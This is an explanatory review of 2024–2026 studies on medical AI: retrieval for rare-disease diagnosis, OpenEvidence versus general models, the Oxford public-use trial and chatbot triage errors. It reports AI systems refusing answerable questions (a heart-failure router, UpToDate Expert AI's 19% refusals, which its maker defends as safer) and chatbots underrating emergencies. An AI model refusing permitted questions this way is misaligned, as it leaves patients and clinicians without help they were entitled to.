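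A much larger test shows why searching may not be the best way to use a collection of cases. In *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset*, Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan (2026) ranked 1,727 diseases for each of 10,895 published cases. Their system combines keyword search, search by meaning and a classifier. Another model then compares the case more closely with the leading diseases, and the system uses captions from medical images to adjust the ranking. A language model explains the result but cannot change it.

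Keyword search over disease descriptions put the correct disease in the top ten for 34% of cases. The full system raised this to 55%, but the classifier alone reached 63%. The classifier was a simple program that had learned from 47,930 other cases which words tend to appear in reports of each disease. Descriptions of actual patients were apparently more useful for this task than summaries of diseases.

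The full system did worst on the diseases that doctors are least likely to recognize. It ranked the correct diagnosis in its top ten 21% of the time for diseases with only one to four cases in the training data, compared with 61% for diseases with 10 to 49 cases.

Evidence is mixed on whether retrieving similar past cases helps. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports substantial gains on rare diseases over GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and attributes them to retrieving validated cases. But when Islam and colleagues added similar cases to their system, the share of correct diseases in the top ten fell from 55% to 51%. The explanations cited more evidence, which raised their average citation score from 0.73 to almost the maximum of 1, so a doctor looking only at the references would have thought the less accurate system was better.

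### Choosing between an answer, a question and a referral

For some questions, the best change is to hold off on searching. A routing system first classifies the question, which determines the next step. It might look up a standard dose, ask a parent for a child's weight before suggesting a dose, or direct someone with chest pain and a swollen leg to urgent care.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues tested a simpler version with 109 questions based on a patient education website. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the questions into three groups. The system answers factual questions directly and begins general advice with a recommendation to consult a professional. It responds with a fixed refusal if a question is high-risk or outside the website's scope. The table shows how the classifier sorted each type of question.

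| Correct category | Direct answer | Answer with a caution | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (66 questions) | 43 | 15 | 8 |
| General advice (17) | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| High-risk or out of scope (26) | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The classifier misrouted 29 questions, 27 of them on the cautious side. Adding an unnecessary caution to 15 factual questions did little harm, but refusals could do more. The system would refuse to tell a patient whether to take certain heart drugs with food, or what to do about dizziness while taking them, even though the website could answer both questions. A person who gets no answer may give up, stop taking the drug or ask a less careful chatbot.

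The opposite mistake can be much worse, because a high-risk question sent to an ordinary search may produce an accurate article that delays urgent care. A router should therefore refer people even when an emergency is unlikely. If *p* is the probability of an emergency, *M* is the harm from missing one and *R* is the harm from an unnecessary referral, referral is the better choice when:

$$p>\frac{R}{M+R}$$

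If missing an emergency is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, referring a patient does less expected harm than not referring them once the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Near that threshold, roughly 99 out of 100 referrals would be unnecessary. That can be reasonable for one person with chest pain, but it could overwhelm a clinic if the system applied the same threshold to every mild symptom.

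The classifier caught all 26 high-risk questions, but with so few examples, its true miss rate could still plausibly be about one in ten. The test may also have been too easy, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions and proposed their categories before two researchers reviewed them. No patients took part, and real patients' messages may mix a harmless question with a dangerous symptom.

Even if this system correctly routed an emergency to a refusal, the user would not get adequate help. Someone with severe chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance, but the system would only reply that it lacks enough information, invite another question, and suggest consulting a professional such as a dietitian, pharmacist or doctor about any concerns.

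## Are search tools built for doctors more reliable than general chatbots?

Comparisons from 2026 had mixed results. In June, one team found that general models gave better answers than OpenEvidence, and another found the reverse. In July, a third team found that four tools built for doctors made fewer severe errors than general models when advising on real consultations. None of the three teams reported separate results for lookup questions and diagnostic ones.

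The June studies also can't show how much retrieval helps, because both compared search tools built for doctors with general models that could search the web too.

### The study that general models won

In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, most of them at NYU Langone Health in New York, compared two clinical tools with three general models. The tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the company behind the UpToDate reference work. The researchers later repeated the comparison with newer models and added questions from clinicians. *Nature Medicine* published that version in June 2026.

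The evaluation has three parts. The first is 500 exam questions from MedQA. The second is 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, with answers graded against checklists by a panel of three AI models. The third is 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT. Three clinicians from a group of twelve rated each answer to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

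The exam and HealthBench scores in the table come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the ratings of real queries come from the study's *Peer Review File*.

| System | Exam questions | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
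| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On the exam, OpenEvidence got only three fewer questions right than Claude. The real queries are better evidence than the exam, and the researchers treat the clinicians' ratings as their main result. All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the two tools built for doctors. Those two tools did about as well as the free summaries in Google's search results.

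OpenEvidence scored lower partly because its answers were less clear, averaging 2.84 for clarity, the lowest of any system. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models refused 1% to 3%. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information.

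The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reported 52 flagged errors for OpenEvidence and 8 for Gemini. These figures count the category labels researchers gave to clinicians' notes, not the errors across the 100 queries. Clinicians could add notes to answers they had scored low, and one note could get several labels. OpenEvidence's 52 labels included 13 for disorganized answers, 12 for leaving out safety-critical information and 4 for factual errors. The general models each had 2 to 4 labels for safety-critical omissions and 1 to 3 for factual errors.

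### The study that OpenEvidence won

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and, on each of five measures, chose the better one or rated them about equal. In all, 149 US physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

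The researchers scored each system by its win difference:

$$\text{win difference}=P(\text{its answer preferred})-P(\text{other answer preferred})$$

OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7 percentage points, averaged over its three rivals. This is the gap in how often physicians preferred each tool's accuracy, not in how often the answers were correct. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's in 14.7%. They judged the two about equal in the other 40% or so, where both answers could have been right or both wrong. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's accuracy margin falls to 9.6 points.

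The table shows OpenEvidence's margin in percentage points. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without citations. A separate group saw the citations too. The last column covers 187 questions from HealthBench.

| Measure | Main analysis | With citations | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 | 14.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 46.2 | 24.7 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 | 27.6 |
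| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 | 18.8 |
| Ease of verification | 26.2 | 59.7 | 25.3 |

Physicians tended to prefer longer answers. This hurt GPT-5.5, whose answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17.2 points when its answer was the shorter one, so length does not explain its lead.

Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that OpenEvidence approached the researchers three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out. The company supplied the questions for the study, helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to physicians and paid those who took part. None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They chose the statistical analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings.

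Those precautions protect the analysis, but they can't correct for a favourable choice of questions or physicians. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians whom OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and just over half of those respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy by 33.8 points and the others by 22.6, so familiarity may have inflated the margin but doesn't explain all of it.

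### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence objected mainly to the two public tests in the *Nature Medicine* study, arguing that general models had seen the questions and answers in training. The journal's reviewers had raised the same concern about the original submission, which contained only the public tests, and Vishwanath's team added the 100 private queries in response. Those queries had never been public, so having seen them in training can't explain the general models' lead on them. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that the previous summer, OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam.

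The company also said that HealthBench rewards style, citing an answer that scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, told Palmer that AI graders tend to reward answers resembling their own. The researchers had already replaced a single OpenAI grader with models from three companies, but they accept that some bias may remain.

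OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product at NYU, and that the paper came after it refused. It demanded a retraction, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required. An interest in a rival product could influence which queries researchers select, and they have published only samples of the 100 queries. It is less likely to have influenced the clinicians' ratings, because the clinicians did not know which system wrote which answer.

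Wolters Kluwer defended UpToDate's refusals, saying that declining a vague or risky question may be safer than answering it. That is plausible when a question leaves out a patient's weight or kidney function. But a refusal helps only if it includes what information is missing, and the published ratings don't show how often UpToDate's refusals included this.

### Why the results differ

On questions from HealthBench, the general models beat OpenEvidence by 14 to 25 points in the first study, but physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers in the second. The studies used different samples of HealthBench questions, but since both drew from the same collection, the source of the questions is unlikely to fully explain the conflicting results.

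Differences in grading may also explain why the two studies disagree. The first study scored HealthBench answers against checklists, while the physicians in the second used their own judgement to compare two answers. Replacing physicians with AI graders does not seem to be enough to reverse the result. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs as the physicians, the models mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best, though they ranked the others differently. The use of checklists may therefore matter more than whether the grader is a physician or an AI.

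Vishwanath's team typed questions into OpenEvidence's website because the company offered them no API (a direct software connection), whereas Feng and colleagues had one. The difference may matter, because Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found that tools built for doctors scored lower through their ordinary interfaces than through APIs in every available comparison. They ran those tests at slightly different times, which could explain some of the gap. If the gap is real, the website results may be closer to what a doctor gets.

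OpenEvidence also changed between the two studies. In the first study, its answers to the public tests date from September 2025 and the general models' answers date from February 2026, which gave the general models an advantage of several months. All the answers to the real queries date from February 2026. Feng and colleagues used the version of OpenEvidence available on 15 June 2026 and newer versions of GPT and Claude.

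The source of the real queries could still matter. One team took them from users of a GPT system and the other from users of OpenEvidence, and in each case the kind of tool the doctors had been using performed best. Doctors may learn which questions a tool handles well and take the rest elsewhere. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short, while those in the second study were far longer. However, the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are each one sentence long.

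Graders in both studies agreed only weakly with one another. On scales where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the NYU raters was 0.10 to 0.20. Among the physicians in the second study, it was 0.23 to 0.38 on four measures and 0.09 on ease of verification. Averaging many ratings can still reveal a real difference, but individual judgements about which answer was better are unreliable.

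The two studies show at most that either kind of tool can outperform the other on real clinical questions, depending on the version, the questions and the grading method. No one has varied these factors one at a time.

### What doctors ask OpenEvidence

The released queries suggest that OpenEvidence's win is mostly evidence of how well it looks up facts. Feng and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 themes, of which "Therapeutics and Toxicity" was the most common, followed by "Evaluation and Management" and "Diagnosis and Prognosis". Questions in the last theme were not necessarily requests for a differential diagnosis. Some may have been about diagnostic criteria, which are already written down.

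None of the 20 printed examples asks what is causing a patient's symptoms. Most ask for something that a guideline, drug reference or research paper could state directly:

- whether oral fluconazole is contraindicated in pregnancy, and what to use instead
- how soon after birth to repeat a blood sugar test in someone with prediabetes
- what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass
- what share of patients in a particular rectal cancer trial had a certain stage of disease.

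A few of the example questions are closer to a patient's case. One is about which antifungal cream to use on an infected skin fold that also contains a draining wound, and another is about how to respond to a low score on a test of a fetus's health. In both, though, the doctor already knows the problem. With only 20 examples, questions about the cause of symptoms could still be up to about 14% of the full set.

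The set also doesn't represent the full range of questions doctors have. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, so rare specialties count as much as common ones. By design, half of the sampled questions contained patient information. The final 620 are those that at least one physician rated. The researchers excluded follow-up questions, in which a doctor might add findings and revise a diagnosis. The Iowa family doctors whom Ely and colleagues followed often asked about the cause of a symptom, so such questions may be scarce here because of what doctors expect from OpenEvidence, not because doctors rarely have them.

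Together, the two studies don't show that OpenEvidence is better at lookup and general models are better at cases. MedQA consists of patient vignettes, but the exam supplied answer options, and OpenEvidence nearly tied with Claude on it. Researchers could now run a fairer test with the released data by labeling each of the 620 questions as lookup or diagnosis and comparing the physicians' preferences for the two groups.

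Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on the *Science* study of emergency patients, uses different tools for fact lookup and difficult cases. "For a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose, I'll use OpenEvidence," he told Spichak. When a difficult case needs a second opinion, he rewrites the question for a general model. This is one expert's habit, not a measurement of reliability, and a study he helped lead gives some reason to question using a general model for difficult cases.

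### Independent tests on clinical cases

In that study, *First, do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues used 100 cases from ten specialties, drawn from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. They added 1,000 variants with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. An AI system could err by recommending a harmful action or leaving out a beneficial one.

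The July 2026 version of the study compares 20 language models with tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that the four tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the language models. The differences among the four tools were small enough to be due to chance. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases.

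These percentages measure what could happen if a doctor treated the AI's advice as complete, not how often patients were injured. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The same rule applied to every system, so it does not obviously explain the tools' lead.

Retrieval may not explain all of the tools' lead either. The general language models scored higher when the researchers told them to give complete recommendations, but the four tools scored lower with the same instruction. Wu and colleagues suspect that the tools already contain carefully written instructions for giving medical advice. The tools still led the best general models under every form of instruction, but the researchers could not test the tools with search switched off.

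OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected that an AI system could do better on a retest because it had seen the questions before. Wu and colleagues had kept 70% of the cases private and checked for this. Two models that they deliberately trained on, or supplied with, the public cases scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the comparison showed that pattern.

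The consultations were often complicated, so the result is evidence that a general model isn't always the better choice for a difficult case. It is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because the test scored the whole plan, including treatment, follow-up and advice to the patient, rather than whether the system named the right condition. The cases also came with a doctor's account of the problem, and the researchers added missing details where necessary.

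*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested triage with 960 prompts based on 30 scenarios. When the right level of urgency was clear and OpenEvidence gave a recommendation, it was correct 71.3% of the time. It rated 12.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health in an earlier study with the same prompts. It also recommended too much care for 68.0% of problems people could have managed at home.

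OpenEvidence judged urgency better when it was given objective clinical data as well as a description of symptoms. The share of emergencies it underestimated fell from 25% to zero, and the rate of unnecessary referrals for minor problems fell from 78.7% to 57.8%. The search tool was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the added patient data. OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of urgency in 65 of the 960 responses, all for less urgent problems described only by their symptoms.

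### Do citations let a doctor check the answer?

US regulation of these tools depends partly on whether doctors can check the advice. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave AI decision-support tools more freedom, as long as doctors can independently check the AI's reasoning. The idea goes back to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely mainly on the software.

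Citations can satisfy that condition for a lookup question, such as one about a standard dose, if the link leads to the right passage. But in tests by Kim and colleagues, the models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

To review a tool's diagnosis, a doctor needs to know which of the patient's findings the tool relied on, which other conditions it considered and what would change its ranking. Citations alone do not provide this information, even if they are all accurate.

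Citations also do little to help doctors catch omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' evaluation. A doctor could open every link and confirm every sentence without discovering that the tool had left out an urgent test. To find that error, the doctor would need knowledge of the case or a second source.

None of the three comparisons checked whether the citations supported the answers. In the main analysis of Feng and colleagues' study, physicians rated source quality and ease of verification without seeing any citations. When another group saw the citations, OpenEvidence's margin for ease of verification was more than twice as large. Physicians thought its answers would be easier to check, but these ratings don't show that they checked them. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and make five ratings.

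The companies are adding other aids. In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which automatically gives an answer a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the studies behind it. A high grade could help a doctor judge a claim about a drug, but strong evidence may not apply to the patient. Doximity has specialists who could notice omissions in its AI answers, but Palmer reports that they review only a subset.

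Doctors may not question a tool for long even when they can. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which 101 physicians wrote plans for the consultation cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but physicians who used it averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case and often left out its good recommendations. If the physicians had included everything GPT-5.4 correctly suggested, the plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' own or GPT-5.4's.

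## What goes wrong when the public asks about symptoms?

A chatbot that diagnoses well from a complete written case can still do little to help someone at home. That person has to decide which details to mention and pick out the right advice from the reply. In a randomized study from the University of Oxford, people struggled with both, and those whose chatbot searched the internet did no better.

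### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and revised each until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a clot in the lungs. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

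The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the NHS's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

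The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with the models' responses to participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

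On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users combined. That puts the control group at no more than about 48%:

$$\frac{0.345}{0.655}\times 1.76\approx 0.93,\qquad \frac{0.93}{1+0.93}\approx 0.48$$

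People in the control group were also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions on the doctors' lists.

The chatbots made no clear difference to the choice of care. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Part of the problem was that the models themselves chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, even when given the whole scenario. A likely reason, according to Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), is that models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, and far less on the free-form decisions that doctors learn to make in practice.

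The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have given up sooner than a worried patient would. But unlike real patients, they had their symptoms written out for them.

### How the right answer got lost

The first problem was that users gave the models incomplete information. All three models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

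Doctors are trained to fill gaps in a patient's account by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the organized case that most tests give a model. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking questions skips the history-taking that those diagnoses relied on.

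Information was lost a second time between the model and the user. Roughly two-thirds of the conversations included a relevant condition, but only about one-third of people then named one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

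Some replies could have misled even a careful reader. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In another, it recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line, although all the participants were in the UK.

In the most alarming example, two people were given the same scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light in very similar messages. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. Neither could have known that a small difference in wording would change the advice so much.

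Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to the human scores. Several of the diagnostic tests described earlier, including *KlinikeBench* and *Hx2Dx*, relied on simulated patients, so their results may overstate how well AI performs in conversations with the public.

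### The model that searched

Bean and colleagues included Command R+ because it uses retrieval, searching the open internet before it answers. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in 73.2% of its conversations, slightly more often than the other two models, though the difference could be due to chance. But its users named an average of about 0.4 relevant conditions per scenario, compared with about 0.6 in the control group, and their choice of care was no better.

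This test could not isolate the effect of retrieval, because nobody used Command R+ with its search switched off. It came closer to comparing people who searched for themselves with people who had a model search for them, and the first group was better at naming the condition. Retrieval could not have fixed either problem, because a search can't supply a symptom the user never typed or influence which of several suggestions the user believes.

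### Newer models and real symptoms

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at diagnosis. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit.

*SymptomAI* is the closest to an update. Its participants described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the model it used, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was well behind the best available models. Among the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the AI's top five suggestions included that diagnosis 77.7% of the time, according to an automated grader. The figure was 72.6% in a separate panel of 1,509 people from the general US population.

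The study also shows that an AI can be designed to reduce the first loss by drawing out more information. The four versions that did this were on average 27.6% more accurate than an ordinary chat, in which the user decided what to mention. It made little difference whether the AI used a doctor's standard questions or made up its own. According to the researchers, every major consumer chatbot at the time let the user decide what to mention.

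The second loss remains untested because the study graded the AI's list, not what people believed or did after reading it. Some participants already knew their diagnosis, which may have affected how they described their symptoms.

A trial in China should help fill this gap. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a plan to randomly assign people to use either DeepSeek or a search engine, then compare their diagnoses and care decisions with their first guesses.

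### Everyday questions with and without retrieval

In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied whether retrieval makes answers to everyday health questions better and less harmful. In autumn 2024, they ran a week-long competition at Penn State in which 34 students and staff put 212 real or imagined health problems to four chatbots. Nine physicians divided up the answers and rated each from 0 to 5 on several measures. They rated 76.2% of the answers as at least average for validity and 67.3% as below average for harm.

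That leaves about a third of the answers with a harm rating of average or above, but the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. One of the $1,000 prizes went to the participant whose entries were the most harmful, which gave people a reason to look for bad answers. Participants also asked some questions while posing as doctors, and those entries had a median harm score of 3, compared with 1 for questions asked as a patient.

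Question length seemed to matter too. Median validity was 2 for questions of 50 to 60 characters, 4 for 60 to 250, and 3 for longer ones. Very short questions probably leave out too much, as in the Oxford conversations.

The researchers then built a version of each model with conventional RAG, which searched textbooks, guidelines and papers from a medical school curriculum and gave the model the five best-matching passages. Seven evaluators, four of them medical students, saw the plain and RAG answers side by side without labels and chose the more clinically appropriate one.

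| Model | Plain answer preferred | RAG answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 0 |

Retrieval clearly made Gemini's answers less appealing, and the results for the two GPT models could be due to chance. But nobody rated the RAG answers for harm, so the study doesn't show whether retrieval made them safer. An evaluator might well prefer a fuller, friendlier answer to a safer one. The result suggests that adding a good medical library to a chatbot does not automatically improve its answers to the public.

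### What the headlines were counting

Much of the 2026 news coverage is based on two studies of older chatbots. *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (Yesil, October 2026) gives the Penn State figures for the 2024 models. *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* (Weaver, 2026) came out on the first day of the conference where the team presented its work, and seems to be about the same study. The researchers used retrieval, which left the models unchanged, but in its announcement, *Calling Doctor GPT*, Penn State confusingly says that they "trained" the models on textbooks.

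The other study audited chatbots' tendency to repeat misinformation. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers asked common health questions worded to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Experts graded each answer as not, somewhat or highly problematic. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of answers were "highly problematic", which appears to be the same audit with a stricter cut-off. The New Daily (2026) notes that the leading questions probably raised the error rate, and that the researchers used the free versions available in February 2025.

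Neither study reports separate error rates for factual questions and symptom questions. The audit mostly covered general information on topics such as vaccines, cancer, nutrition and stem cells. The wellness site mindbodygreen reports that chatbots did worse on the audit's open-ended questions and gives "Should I be worried about this symptom?" as an example, but the example is the site's own, and the audit is weak evidence about such questions. The Penn State entries were mostly health problems that needed an explanation, so their 24% error rate is closer to a figure for symptoms. The audit's error rate of about half and the Penn State rate therefore apply to different tasks, and neither describes a current model.

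### Missed emergencies and needless alarm

A chatbot can rate a problem as less urgent than it is or as more urgent, and a single accuracy figure hides which.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 vignettes, each in 16 variations. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department at once.

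Two other studies tested general chatbots. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers breathing problems, and *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) covers mental health. The table lists the two kinds of error separately.

| System and type of case | Emergency or high-risk cases rated too low | Cases rated too high |
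|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, general medicine | 33 of 64 (51.6%) | 83 of 128 non-urgent (64.8%) |
| ChatGPT-5.5, breathing problems | 4 of 50 (8%) | 8 of all 150 (5.3%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, breathing problems | 8 of 50 (16%) | 10 of all 150 (6.7%) |
| Grok 4.1, breathing problems | 11 of 50 (22%) | 11 of all 150 (7.3%) |
| GPT-5.4, mental health | 0 of 28 | 17 of 28 least urgent (60.7%) |

The last column mixes two measures. In the breathing-problems study, it counts needless alarm among all responses, including those to serious cases, whose urgency a chatbot could hardly overrate. In the other two studies, it covers only the least urgent cases, where overrating the urgency is the only possible mistake.

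For people at home, ChatGPT Health's rate of needless alarm was higher than the table suggests. When non-urgent vignettes gave only symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care 95.3% of the time, compared with 34.4% when they also included test results and measurements such as temperature. Most of these errors were mild, such as suggesting a routine appointment for a problem that would go away on its own, and it never sent a non-urgent case to an emergency department.

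The 51.6% rate of missed emergencies received the most attention, but it comes from only two illnesses: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. It seems to have trouble with illnesses that are becoming dangerous but do not look dramatic yet. One asthma response identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign of trouble, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

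OpenAI told Pulse, a UK publication for health professionals, that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers gave the same vignettes to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original instructions, the models underrated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases by choosing one letter, it was 21%.

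The free answers were less dangerous than the 50% figure suggests. In every "miss", the model advised getting medical help the same day, which graders had to record as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the person to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the official view that the person with asthma had to go to an emergency department.

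Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that it is safe. About 60% of the free answers in their study made the decision depend on something the user still had to check or report. That advice is sensible if the person follows it, but the Oxford participants often failed to act on much simpler suggestions. Nobody in either triage study had to read the advice and decide what to do.

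The advice can also shift when someone else plays down the symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues added such a remark from a friend or relative to borderline cases, and the share of recommendations that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable.

ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, was less predictable. It appeared in only four of 14 additional vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For another patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger.

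*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with an older kind of tool, the NHS 111 online symptom checker, on ten vignettes in September 2025. Of the 30 urgency ratings, 27 were right, one was too low and two were too high. That is too few to rank the tools, but they differed greatly in how many questions they asked. NHS 111 flagged three emergencies on its opening page and asked between eight and 22 questions about each of the other cases. ChatGPT asked one question in the whole test, and Gemini asked none. This did not hurt the chatbots' accuracy because the vignettes already contained the relevant facts, but a real user's first message would often leave them out.

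None of these studies tested the AI summaries in search results. Vishwanath and colleagues rated Google's summaries about as highly as two tools built for doctors, but the questions came from clinicians. A few search words give the AI even less information than a chatbot conversation does, so more could be lost between user and model. The summaries would also complicate a repeat of the Oxford study, because many people in a control group using ordinary search would now read AI answers too.

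### Why a cited answer can hide unsafe reassurance

A chatbot with search might tell the woman whose chest hurts when she breathes in that a strained muscle is a common cause, that the pain usually settles with rest, and that she should see a doctor if it gets worse. Each sentence could be true and link to a respected health website, but the answer would still be dangerous if she had a clot in her lungs and a swollen leg that she did not think to mention.

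Checking the links would not help her, because the cited page would confirm what the chatbot wrote about muscle strain. She might even trust the answer more after reading it.

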